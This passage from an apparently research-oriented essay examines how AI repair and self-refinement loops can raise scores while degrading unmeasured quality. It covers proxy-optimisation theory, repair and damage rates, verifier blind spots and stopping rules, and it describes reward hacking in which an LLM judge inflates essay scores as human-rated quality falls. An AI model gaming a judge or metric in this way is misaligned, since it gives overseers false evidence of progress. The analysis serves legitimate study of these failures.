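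Neth proposes two conditions instead. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest utility has some unscored attribute above its floor. By Theorem 1, the scored optimum then cannot be the best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some unscored attribute is above its floor in the draft, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the draft. Complete optimisation then gives a worse result than leaving the draft unchanged.

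The example satisfies Minimal Balance, since its best state is (5, 5, 5, 5). It does not satisfy Actual Balance at the draft, (3, 3, 5, 5), because with *c* alone at zero the other three attributes can reach 5.77 each, for a utility of 17.32, which is higher than the draft's 16. The result is still worse than the draft, because the robot drives both *c* and *d* to zero, and the best utility available then is 14.14. This suggests a simpler test, which compares the draft's utility with that of the best feasible state where *every* unscored attribute is at its floor. In this example, the robot makes any draft above 14.14 worse and any draft below it better.

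A developer can make that comparison by ranking the versions, without putting numbers on quality. For the withdrawal function, most banks would prefer a first draft that fails two tests but refuses bad withdrawals to a version that passes all four tests but lets customers take money they do not have.

Neth also distinguishes two kinds of loss. *Ideal proxy loss* is the shortfall from the best feasible state, here 20 − 14.14 = 5.86. *Actual proxy loss* is the shortfall from the starting point, here 16 − 14.14 = 1.86. For the weaker draft, with a utility of 10, the actual loss is −4.14, which is a gain, but the ideal loss is still 5.86. A loop may therefore improve on its first draft and still fall well short of the best feasible result.

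### Workers paid for only some of their tasks

Economists studied the same problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and concentrate on the basic skills that standardised exams cover.

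Suppose that an employer can measure effort on one task exactly and cannot measure effort on another. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, if the worker puts some effort into both, the best bonus per unit of measured effort is

α = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ ÷ *C*₂₂)

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, respectively. The fraction, which comes from the worker's cost of effort, is how much effort the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. The bonus should be smaller than *B*₁ if the tasks compete for the worker's time, which makes the fraction positive, and larger if they help each other, which makes it negative.

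In the extreme case, a builder divides a fixed amount of effort between craftsmanship, which nobody can measure, and finishing on time. Without any craftsmanship, the job is worth nothing to the homeowner. On a fixed wage, the builder is willing to divide the effort as the homeowner asks, but with any bonus for punctuality, the builder puts all of it into finishing on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the best contract here has no bonus, even though the homeowner can measure punctuality and the builder responds strongly to incentives.

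*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applied this lesson to AI and warned that rewarding only the measurable task may degrade performance on the unmeasurable one. In a repair loop, the criterion and its feedback take the place of the bonus. The counterpart of a fixed wage would be to ask for a revision without any check, but when Shinn and colleagues removed the self-written tests from their loop, it solved fewer problems than a single attempt did.

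A worker on a bonus may still take some pride in tasks that don't count towards it, and a language model does not lose its habits of writing decent code when a test fails. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, include this remaining motivation in their version of the model. An AI system divides a finite amount of computation among the dimensions of quality, with diminishing returns on each. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how strongly the evaluation drives the system's behaviour. An unscored dimension with true weight *w* has an effective weight of (1 − λ)*w*, and a scored one has λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*, where *r* is its weight in the score. Wang and Huang prove that unscored dimensions never receive more computation than they would in the best allocation, and that overall quality falls short of the best. They compare the system's allocation with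 the best one, not with an earlier draft, so their result does not by itself predict that a loop will make a draft worse.

The four-attribute example is a special case of their model and shows how much λ matters. Let the effort on each attribute be the square of its level, so that the budget is 100, and set every *w* and *r* to 1. At the optimum, the level of the unscored attributes is (1 − λ) times that of the scored ones. If λ is 0.5, the system ends at (6.32, 6.32, 3.16, 3.16) with a utility of 18.97, above the draft's 16. If λ is 0.9, it ends at (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70) with a utility of 15.48. In this example, the result is worse than the draft only if λ exceeds 6/7, or about 0.86, which means the evaluation must dominate behaviour almost completely. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing a system's behaviour with and without evaluation, but they report no estimates.

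The same arithmetic applies to a score that includes every attribute but weights them badly. A λ of 0.9 has the same effect as giving *c* and *d* a tenth of the weight of *a* and *b*. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for worlds in which the attributes are bounded. The frontier is the set of states from which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the worst state on the frontier has utility *η*, then some score that rises with every attribute leads to an outcome no better than *η*. In the example, (10, 0, 0, 0) is on the frontier, so a score that counts all four attributes could still lead to a utility of 10.

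Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that values both meals served and customer satisfaction but ends up sacrificing satisfaction completely. They prove that scores with this effect exist, but they don't show that designers are likely to choose one. With weights of two to one, the four-attribute example loses only about 5% of the best utility. But the rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues examined gave very little weight to avoiding faults, which is closer to the harmful case. Adding a neglected property to a rubric may therefore do little if its weight is small.

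### A decline that no shortage forces

All of these arguments depend on scarcity. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) constructs a decline in quality that doesn't. Its programs answer *n* = 2*k* tasks, and a check runs each program with a time limit. The bounded score is the number of correct answers that arrive within the limit, while the true score also includes correct answers that arrive later.

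The first program answers every task correctly, but too slowly to earn any points. Each update makes one of the slow answers fast and replaces another slow answer with a wrong one. After *i* updates, the program has *i* fast correct answers, *n* − 2*i* slow correct ones and *i* wrong ones. The bounded score is *i* and the true score is *n* − *i*. By the last of the *k* updates, the bounded score has climbed from 0 to *k*, and the true score has dropped from 2*k* to *k*. With six tasks, the run looks like this:

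| Updates accepted | Fast and correct | Slow and correct | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Every program in the construction can be written, because each needs only a few fixed thresholds and a delay just longer than the time limit. The gate also applies its own criterion without error. Moser and colleagues prove elsewhere in the paper that no automatic gate can accept all real improvements and nothing else if programs may run for any length of time. Such a gate is possible for the bounded score, however, because there is a time limit and the list of proposals is finite. The decline in the table occurs under a gate of this kind.

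A repairer need not propose these updates. It could speed up one answer and leave the others unchanged, and the bounded score would rise just as much. The example therefore proves that overall quality can decline in every round, but it does not show how often a decline occurs.

Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit. This would expose the loss only if the evaluation includes an earlier version. After the third update, the bounded and true scores are both 3, so testing only the final program with a longer limit reveals no discrepancy. The loss appears when the first program is tested with the same longer limit and scores 6.

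### How well real loops fit the premises

Both of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems concern optimisation to the end, but many loops stop as soon as the check passes. If the loop in the four-attribute example stops at a score of 10, it may stop at (5, 5, 5, 5), the best state of all, or at (5, 5, 0, 0), with a utility of 10. The theorems don't determine which, so a decline is no longer certain, but a pass still does not show that the unscored attributes were preserved. A threshold above 14 guarantees a loss from this draft however carefully the repairer works, because a state with a score above 14 cannot have a utility above 16. The theorems therefore apply better to a loop that pushes a speed or a rating as high as possible than to one that has to pass four tests.

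One objection is that a poor draft can improve in every respect at once. From (1, 1, 1, 1), where utility is 4, even fully optimising *a* and *b* more than triples utility. The loop therefore need not end below its starting point, but it still falls short of the best result. The objection also fits the finding of Vaccarino and colleagues that self-review raised accuracy on the constraint problems, where many first drafts did not run.

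Some properties also rise together. Splitting a tangled function into clear parts may make it easier both to read and to correct. In the first step of the proof of Theorem 1, the robot gives up security to gain correctness, which would be impossible if security could not fall without correctness falling too. Only attributes that can fall without lowering the checked ones are at risk. Wang and Huang find that effort on scored dimensions also benefits related unscored ones, which weakens the distortion but does not remove it as long as the relationship is imperfect.

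Published studies of code rarely measure enough properties to show which ones improve together. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving code written by language models, and only 70 measured any quality besides the one they targeted. Among the reported gains in a targeted quality, correctness was unchanged, mixed or lower in about a quarter of cases and unreported in nearly 30%, so fewer than half of these gains can have come with a reported gain in correctness. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025) found that asking models for better security, maintainability or efficiency gave unstable results on real software problems.

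Kadam also found in experiments that maintainability and security rose with general capability across thirteen current models. Kadam then tested a loop that used warnings from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. The loop was compared with best-of-*n* sampling, which spends the same number of model calls on independent answers and keeps the highest-ranked one. The loop was clearly better only on the analyser's own count of problems, and a judging model rated the loop's code lower for every model tested. Properties that rise together from one model to the next may therefore stop doing so when a loop targets one of them. The result does not establish a trade-off, though, because the loop could simply have damaged the code while rewriting it, which would also explain the lower ratings.

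The shared limit is the premise that fits worst. A maximum length is a real limit, because a fact added to a full page displaces another. Speed and readability often compete too. But the withdrawal function had no such limit, since keeping the validation would have taken only one more line. Wang and Huang suggest that the limit is computation, which is always finite. That explains why a repairer may fail to add validation, but it is less convincing when a repairer deletes existing validation, since leaving a line alone takes almost no effort. It applies better to loops that rewrite the whole artifact from scratch each round, because the repairer must then spend effort reproducing the earlier content.

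Without a shared limit, nothing pushes unscored attributes towards their floors, and neither theorem applies. But the score still gives the repairer no reason to protect those attributes. An edit that removes one passes as easily as an edit that keeps it, so they can decline without a trade-off if edits sometimes break things by accident.

### Holding attributes fixed and updating the score

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to forbid the robot to change any unscored attribute. Every gain in the score then raises utility, because nothing else changes. From (3, 3, 5, 5), the robot can go no further than (5, 5, 5, 5). It can still stop short of the best result. From (3, 3, 2, 2), it stops at (6.78, 6.78, 2, 2), where utility is 17.56 rather than the maximum of 20. The remedy is hard to apply in practice because the robot must leave alone a large set of attributes that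 nobody has listed. A gate that rejects any revision that lowers a protected property is a partial substitute, because it covers only the properties someone has named.

The second remedy is to let the person inspect the state at regular intervals and then change the score or switch the robot off. This is not enough if the robot may waste resources. In the worst case, it destroys a large amount of an unscored attribute for a tiny gain in the score, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which lowers an unscored attribute only to free resources for scored ones. They also assume that the robot changes the world only a little between inspections.

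The person should then score the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, the utility gained per unit of the shared resource. In the four-attribute example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level *x* is 1/(2*x*), so the person should score the lowest attributes. At (3, 3, 5, 5) these are *a* and *b*. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four are equal, and the person should stop. If the robot has already reached (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74), the person should switch to scoring *c* and *d*. Each such step is certain to raise utility as long as the robot stays close to the state that the person last inspected.

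Combining the two remedies gives the strongest guarantee. At each inspection, the person scores the most and least sensitive attributes and holds the others fixed. Under standard assumptions about the shapes of *U* and *C*, this process converges to the best feasible state. The combination also requires the most information, because the person must know the current level of every attribute and how much a small increase in each is worth. The developer who added a fifth test for the withdrawal function also updated the score, but knew of only one loss.

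## How harm builds up over rounds, and when to stop

Accidental damage adds up over rounds, even when it is rare in each one. Suppose each round has a 5% chance of breaking an unmeasured property, such as refusing negative withdrawals, and nothing ever restores it. The chance that the property survives ten rounds is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If a program has five such properties that break independently, the chance that all five survive ten rounds is about 8%.

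A property would survive ten rounds 28% of the time at the 11.8% damage rate that Vaccarino and colleagues measured for self-review, and 88% of the time at the 1.3% rate of their gated system. But a repairer also fixes things, so whether another round is worth running depends on how often it fixes and damages things, and on how good the artifact already is.

### Repair, damage and the break-even point

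*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop with four probabilities and treats an artifact as either valid or invalid as a whole.

| Symbol | Name | Probability that |
|---|---|---|
| ρ₀ | False acceptance | the verifier accepts an invalid artifact |
| ρ₁ | False rejection | the verifier rejects a valid artifact |
| α | Repair rate | one round makes an invalid artifact valid |
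| β | Damage rate | one round makes a valid artifact invalid |

Let *Q*(*t*) be the share of artifacts that are valid after *t* rounds, and suppose that every artifact goes through another round. The valid ones afterwards are those that were valid and escaped damage, plus those that were invalid and got repaired:

*Q*(*t*+1) = *Q*(*t*)(1 − β) + (1 − *Q*(*t*))α

Subtracting *Q*(*t*) from both sides gives the change, α(1 − *Q*(*t*)) − β*Q*(*t*), which is zero at the break-even point, *Q*(*t*) = α/(α + β). On average, a round helps below that point and does harm above it.

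If each round repairs 30% of invalid artifacts (α = 0.3) and damages 10% of valid ones (β = 0.1), the break-even point is 75% validity. Starting from 90%, one round damages 9% of the total and repairs 3%, so validity falls to 84%. A second round lowers it to about 80%, and further rounds bring it closer to 75%. Starting from 50%, the same repairer raises validity to 60% in one round and then approaches 75% from below. In the example of the unmeasured property, α = 0, so the break-even point is zero and every round is harmful.

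*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) had already derived this recursion for models that revise their own answers, and *MarkovScale* (2026) uses the same two states. Wu and colleagues also account for the verifier's errors.

Because of the break-even point, a model that damages few of its right answers can lose accuracy by revising, while one that damages many can gain. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models revise their answers once without new evidence. On yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and damaged 5.4% of its right ones, which gives a break-even point of 87%. Its initial accuracy was already 89%, and revision lowered it by 1.1 points. On school mathematics problems, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B also repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers but damaged 19.1% of its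 right ones, for a break-even point of 65%. Its initial accuracy was only 17%, and revision raised it by 25.5 points, a net gain that does not show how many right answers were damaged.

These rates depend on the model, task and instructions. Zhang asked 11 models to reconsider the same answers, using differently worded requests. The wordings that pushed harder for a change increased damage more than they increased repair.

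In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) asked two small models to find and fix bugs in short C++ programs for up to 100 turns. The models saw only the current program, with no test results and no history. Hidden tests scored every version, but the loop did not use the scores, so correctness itself was a quality the loop did not measure. Among programs that started out correct, the damage rate ranged from 1.5% to 42% per turn, depending on the model, the randomness of its sampling and the form of its edits. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, making one small edit at a time with no randomness, repaired 6.2% of incorrect programs and damaged 29.3% of correct ones per turn. Its break-even point, where repairs and damage balance, was therefore about 17% of programs correct.

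Small edits did more damage than rewriting the whole file, perhaps because programs of about 40 lines are easy to reproduce in full. Some runs never settled. In one, the model changed a length from `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, then changed it back in the next turn, each time explaining why the previous version was a bug.

Some newer models do far less damage when they revise. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), models classified astronomical observations and then reconsidered a few dozen cases in which they had little confidence. Claude Opus 4.7 changed none of its correct answers to wrong ones, while GPT-5.4 changed 18.75% or 30% of its correct answers to wrong ones, depending on its reasoning setting. These percentages are rough because there were so few cases. New evidence also helps. In *CounterRefine* (2026), Claude 4.6 searched for evidence against its draft answers to factual questions, and revision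 corrected 4.2% of all answers and made 0.2% wrong. Those figures imply that revision would raise accuracy unless more than about 97% of the drafts were already correct.

Accurately telling a model whether its answer is right prevents most damage, even without revealing the solution. When *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) did this for multiple-choice questions, models kept 97 to 99.9% of their correct answers. But they repaired only 17 to 41% of the wrong ones, and random guessing among the remaining options would have repaired a third.

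### When the pass rate rises and validity falls

A developer usually sees the share of artifacts that pass, not the share that are valid. The verifier accepts a valid artifact with probability 1 − ρ₁ and an invalid one with probability ρ₀, so the pass rate is

*A* = (1 − ρ₁)*Q* + ρ₀(1 − *Q*) = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)*Q*

Wu and colleagues call the factor 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ the verifier's discrimination, *J*. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts valid and invalid artifacts equally often. If the error rates stay constant, a change in *Q* changes *A* by *J* times as much. With any verifier better than chance, *J* is positive, so *A* and *Q* rise and fall together.

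When validity falls, the pass rate can therefore rise only if the error rates change. For example, validity might drop from 0.90 to 0.84 over a round while the false rejection rate stays at 0.1. If the false acceptance rate rises from 0.2 to 0.5 over the same round, the pass rate goes from 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.830 to 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.84 = 0.836, which the developer sees as a slight improvement.

Wu and colleagues also name low discrimination as a cause of such divergence. Under their formula, though, a low but constant *J* only flattens changes in the pass rate. The pass rate can still mislead, because chance variation in a small sample may then outweigh the real change.

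The formula assumes that the verifier rechecks every artifact in every round. But most loops stop working on an artifact once it passes, and they report how many have passed so far. That total can never fall, and it can diverge from the number of valid artifacts even when error rates are constant.

Suppose a loop starts with 1,000 artifacts, 900 of them valid, and the verifier accepts 20% of invalid artifacts (ρ₀ = 0.2) and rejects 10% of valid ones (ρ₁ = 0.1). The first check accepts 810 valid artifacts and 20 invalid ones. It rejects 90 valid and 80 invalid ones, which go to the repairer. If the repairer fixes 30% of the invalid artifacts it receives (α = 0.3) and breaks 10% of the valid ones (β = 0.1), 105 of these 170 are valid after the repair, and the total number of valid artifacts rises from 900 to 915. Repairing all 1,000 would have lowered it to 840. Stopping once an artifact passes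 helps here because only 53% of the rejected artifacts were valid, below the 75% at which repair breaks as many artifacts as it fixes.

If the same 170 rejected artifacts go to a repairer with a damage rate of 0.8, whose break-even point is 27%, only 42 of them are valid afterwards. The total number of valid artifacts falls from 900 to 852. The next check accepts about 63 of the 170, so the running total of passes rises from 830 to 893.

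Repeated checking also gives an invalid artifact more chances to be accepted. If each check errs independently and no repair succeeds, a false acceptance rate of 0.2 lets 67% of invalid artifacts pass within five checks. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) warns that false acceptances can accumulate this way even when a verifier is reliable on isolated queries, especially when the generator adapts to the verifier's earlier verdicts. It uses past runs with known answers to set a stopping rule that limits the probability that the first accepted answer is wrong. A false acceptance also ends the work too early, so *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026), a study of loops that edit code for drawings, recommends testing a verifier inside the loop as well as on its own. It found that the same verifier could help one generator and hinder another.

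### How errors gather where the verifier is blind

The false acceptance rate can rise even if the verifier never changes, because it is the share of the remaining invalid artifacts that the verifier accepts. Suppose the verifier detects the faults in 60 of 100 invalid artifacts and misses those in the other 40. If the repairer uses the feedback to fix 30 of the 60, 70 invalid artifacts remain. The verifier still misses 40 of them, so the false acceptance rate rises from 40% to 57%.

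Quality has improved in this example, since 30 more artifacts are valid. It would decline only if the repairer also caused damage that the verifier misses.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studies this concentration of undetected errors in a system that retrains a model instead of revising a single output. A cheap model answers each question, and a verifier either accepts the answer or replaces it with one from a stronger model. The system then trains the cheap model only on the replacements, so the training does not directly correct errors that the verifier accepts.

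They tested the idea in a simulation with an artificial classification task and a verifier that accepted every answer in one region of the inputs. At the start, the cheap model was wrong 43.8% of the time and the verifier accepted 76% of those errors, so 33.4% of the delivered answers were wrong. After eight rounds of training, the model's error rate had fallen to 30.4%, but the verifier accepted about 82% of the remaining errors, so 24.9% of the delivered answers were still wrong. The verifier's estimate of that share was 4.6%. With a perfect verifier, the delivered error fell to zero.

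The simulation shows errors concentrating in the blind region, but that region is built in, so the simulation cannot show how large the effect is in practice. Delivered quality also improved over the rounds, because some of what the model learned from detected errors carried over to undetected ones.

Measurements on real language models gave a different result. Rajput and colleagues ran the training loop on school mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5-7B as the small model and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The verifier's estimate of the error rate in delivered answers stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. The true rate for a copy of the model left out of this training stayed near 13%. The increase came from the training, which damaged the small model with every teacher they tried. The experiment confirms that a loop's own verifier can miss a serious decline, but not that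 a loop which improves the model will concentrate its errors, because none of the loops they ran improved the model. The result also comes from a single training run.

The same study also took measurements that involved no training, and these apply more directly to repair loops. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the false acceptance rate rose from 12% for answers by a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 55% for one with 14 billion, then levelled off. Stronger models made fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors got past the verifier. On harder problems, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini cut the false acceptance rate from 42% to between 5 and 9%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the answers when only 39% were wrong, so some of the answers it rejected were correct. A repair loop would try to fix those correct answers and could damage them.

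### Collapse under deliberate stress

Wu and colleagues tested their model on mathematics, code and tool use, with generators of three to eight billion parameters. In most settings the same small model wrote the answer, judged it eight times per round and repaired it. The loop did not use the answer keys, unit tests or program runs that established true validity.

Their main stress test gives the repairer an altered copy of the problem while the verifier sees the original. In one case, the correct answer was 75 dollars for 150 minutes charged in ten-minute intervals, but only four of the eight judgements accepted it. The repairer, whose copy had 17-minute intervals, competently rewrote the solution to get 40 dollars. Six of the eight judgements accepted the new answer. Stale or garbled context could cause a similar mismatch in practice, but the researchers created this one deliberately.

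One run combined the stress with poor first drafts. A limit of 256 tokens cut many of them short, and only 45% were valid. Two rounds of repair finished the incomplete solutions and raised validity to 87%. From round three, the repairer received altered problems, and by round six only 12% of the answers were valid. When Wu and colleagues instead drew independent answers with the same budget, validity stayed between 47% and 85%. The design of the run produced both the rise and the collapse, so the result shows what repeated rewriting can do when conditions change midway, but not how often validity rises and then falls this way.

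With Qwen2.5-3B on school mathematics, running five rounds regardless of the verdicts raised validity from 0.740 to 0.875 in the normal, favourable setting but lowered it from 0.700 to 0.116 under the stress condition. Validity fell in six of the eight settings, including four with deliberately altered problems, and their damage rates ranged from 0.615 to 0.938.

Constant rates fit neither of these results well. In the favourable setting, the first-round rates (α = 0.423, β = 0.020) predict a validity of about 0.94 after five rounds. Actual validity was lower because the repairer fixed the easy errors first, and its repair rate fell from 0.415 in round one to 0.032 in round five. Under stress, the first-round rates (α = 0.320, β = 0.786) predict that validity will settle at 0.289, but it fell well below that. A developer who measures the rates only once can therefore be too optimistic about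 later rounds in both good and bad conditions.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a stronger verifier does not remove the danger. It does not make the repairer safer, but it can keep valid answers from being sent for repair if the loop uses its verdicts. On a set of harder mathematics problems, the verifier's discrimination was 0.77, yet five fixed rounds cut validity from 0.798 to 0.150 because they ran regardless of the verdict. With a rule that used the verdicts and the true error rates, validity stayed at 0.798.

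### Stopping at the break-even point

Their stopping rule, VRR-Stop, applies the break-even point to one artifact at a time. It estimates the probability *b* that the current version is valid, and it orders another repair only if *b* is below α/(α + β). The estimate starts from the usual validity of first drafts. If *S* of *M* judgements accept the version, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that it is valid by

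[(1 − ρ₁)^*S* × ρ₁^(*M*−*S*)] ÷ [ρ₀^*S* × (1 − ρ₀)^(*M*−*S*)]

Suppose that 90% of first drafts are valid, ρ₀ = 0.2 and ρ₁ = 0.1. If four of eight judgements accept a draft, *b* falls from 0.90 to 0.47. The loop should then repair the draft if the break-even point is 0.75, but stop if it is 0.289, as in the stress test. If five judgements accept the draft, *b* is 0.97 and the loop should stop in both cases. After each repair, the rule uses α and β to update *b* before the next vote.

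To apply the rule, a developer needs estimates of all four rates. Wu and colleagues estimate the verifier's error rates from repeated votes, without knowing which answers are right. To estimate α and β, they use up to 300 pairs of answers from before and after repair, all with known validity. The rule therefore still requires validity labels from outside the loop at least once.

VRR-Guard is a simpler fallback, recommended when the estimates are unreliable. It keeps the best version so far and replaces it only if a new version gets at least five more of the eight votes. The table gives the share of valid answers under each policy.

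| Setting | No repair | Five fixed rounds | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, favourable | 0.740 | 0.875 | 0.845 | 0.810 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, stress | 0.700 | 0.116 | 0.722 | 0.742 |
| Mistral-7B, stress | 0.507 | 0.047 | 0.463 | 0.487 |
| Llama-3-8B, stress | 0.803 | 0.057 | 0.223 | 0.793 |
| Harder mathematics | 0.798 | 0.150 | 0.798 | 0.796 |

VRR-Stop's headline result is a 60.6-point lead over five fixed rounds of repair in the Qwen2.5-3B stress setting. Five fixed rounds is a weak baseline, since few developers would keep repairing an answer that had already passed. Stopping as soon as a majority of judgements accepted the answer scored 0.690, and leaving every draft alone scored 0.700. VRR-Stop beat no repair by 2.2 points, which is within the range of chance.

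The Llama-3-8B row shows how the rule can fail. The model barely distinguished valid from invalid answers (*J* = 0.03) and rejected 61% of valid answers. The method for estimating error rates put this figure at 8%, so the rule treated ordinary rejections as strong evidence of error and kept repairing valid answers. More data made the estimate worse, because the votes for valid and invalid answers looked almost the same.

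VRR-Guard avoided the collapse mainly by leaving drafts unchanged. With a margin of five votes out of eight, no later version can replace one that already has four. The correct answer of 75 dollars had exactly four, so the fallback would have kept it. However, VRR-Guard also lost the improvement in the favourable setting. Other acceptance rules also discard bad revisions, and one of them, *TAME* (2026), adds statistical guarantees.

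Neither policy accounts for anything beyond the next round. In the run that peaked at 87%, VRR-Stop ended at 69% because it relied on rates measured in the first round, and the problems changed in the third.

### How many rounds help

In studies of code repair, most of the gain comes early. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, ran existing tools for writing code, writing tests and translating programs with up to ten repairs each. The first three or four repairs produced most of the improvement, and the gains were close to zero after the fifth to seventh. The design of the tool and its feedback affected this pattern more than the choice among three inexpensive models did. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, tested seven models on short Python problems and found that two repairs produced 76 to 95% of the gain from four.

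These curves cannot show a decline in unmeasured properties. Arimbur counts a problem as solved from the first time its program passes, so the score cannot fall. Kiecker and colleagues likewise count completed tasks, and they acknowledge that their automated checks may miss overall software quality. The programs that pass late have been edited the most. If each repair has a 5% chance of damaging an unmeasured property, that property survives one repair 95% of the time and four repairs 81% of the time. Both studies would count a program that passed after one repair and a program that passed after four as equally successful.

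More rounds can also be useless without being harmful. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that 53% of the total gain came from the first repair. Of the runs that never recovered, between 38% and 49% produced the same wrong program for ten attempts. Showing the model its full history of attempts did not raise the recovery rate, and lowered it by 7.5 points on the hardest problems. Detecting a repeated program takes little compute, so a loop can check for one and then stop or start again from a new draft.

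The useful number of rounds varies with the model and the type of question. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 kept improving from round to round, while other models levelled off early. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that models writing free-form answers corrected many errors in the first few rounds, then increasingly turned right answers into wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions, the same models rarely changed an answer in either direction.

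A fixed limit of three or four rounds is a reasonable default for controlling cost, but it doesn't replace an estimate of damage. As the repair rate falls, a lower damage rate is enough to make the next round harmful on average. In Wu and colleagues' favourable setting, with validity near 0.875 and a repair rate of 0.032, a damage rate of 0.5% would be enough.

Feedback can come from something other than the score that the developer wants to raise. Wang, Feng and colleagues (*Apodex Discovery*, 2026) had a model review the recorded steps of AI agents working on long research tasks. The reviewer looked for faults such as unsupported claims and never saw the final score. For each run it judged deficient, it wrote a note on what to correct, and the agent retried the task with that note. Of 434 such runs, 204 scored higher the second time, 144 scored the same and 86 scored lower. The average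 gain was 0.155 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In one case, an agent estimated how many valuable documents a group of sources contained. It assumed each source held about 100 documents and arrived at a total of 108, when the true figure was 1,505. The reviewer pointed out that the agent had never measured the size of the sources. On its second attempt, the agent sampled the sources properly and estimated 2,471, which was closer but too high.

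The note could not reveal the score, so the agent could not simply tailor its work to the score. But no comparison group repeated the task without a note, and runs chosen for their faults tend to do better on a second try anyway. In clinical reporting, 41 runs improved and one declined, while in the document-counting task 27 improved and 21 declined. Each agent got only one note and made a fresh attempt, so the experiment does not measure the damage that builds up when a loop keeps editing the same artifact. Still, a fifth of the repeated runs scored lower, so the first result is worth keeping until someone has compared the two.

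## Text and instructions revised to satisfy a judge

No calculation can settle whether an essay has improved, so experiments on essays need human graders. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) ran a repair loop on essays with a language model as the verifier, then hired people to grade the results. *Reward hacking* here means that a score rises while the quality it stands for stagnates or falls.

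### One model as author and judge

One experiment started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. A rubric covered conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth of ideas, vividness of detail, and style, with a score from 1 to 10 for each item and for the essay overall. In each of five rounds, a model acting as judge scored the essay and suggested changes, and the same model acting as author rewrote it. This produced six versions of each essay, counting the original. Some runs used GPT-3.5 in both roles and others used GPT-4.

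The 23 human graders were native English speakers with a background in the humanities. Three of them graded each version, using the same rubric as the judge. No grader saw more than one version from the same run, so nobody could reward an essay for looking like an improvement on the previous one. Pan and colleagues also collected scores from an *offline judge*, which was the same model with the same rubric. It scored one essay at a time, without the dialogue between author and judge, and its scores did not affect the rewriting.

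With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. As the rounds went on, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and then levelled off, while the human scores fell at the end. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores.

Only on grammar and punctuation did the human scores keep rising along with the judge's. On depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one round or fell in the last few. A developer who spot-checked the essays only for grammar would have concluded that the loop was working.

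The judge and the graders had the same rubric, so the gap between their scores is verifier error. A verifier that rechecks every version can report progress while quality declines only if its error rates change, and this experiment shows one way that can happen. The two judges differed only in what they had read, so the dialogue must have inflated the scores. The author and both judges were the same model, so sharing a model cannot fully explain the inflation, although Pan and colleagues suspect that it leads author and judge to exploit the same shortcuts.

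The researchers also varied whether each role could see one or three earlier rounds. The gap appeared when both roles saw the same number, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. This is odd, because the gap did appear when both roles saw only one round, which gave them less history in total. The researchers suggest that a shared history may lead both roles to misread the rubric in the same way, but they did not test this directly. A smaller gap also doesn't necessarily mean a better essay, since the gap can close because the judge becomes stricter.

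The effect was weaker with GPT-4. Its scores were still inflated, and the human scores lagged behind them in the middle rounds but rose again towards the end. Stronger models may be less prone to the problem, but two models from one company are too few to establish a trend.

### Posts that became more toxic

The graders in the essay study applied only the rubric, so the study could not detect losses in quality that the rubric does not cover. The rubric rewards vivid detail but has no item for truth. If the author had invented a touching childhood scene, the judge and the graders could all have raised their scores, even though the applicant could not honestly submit the essay.

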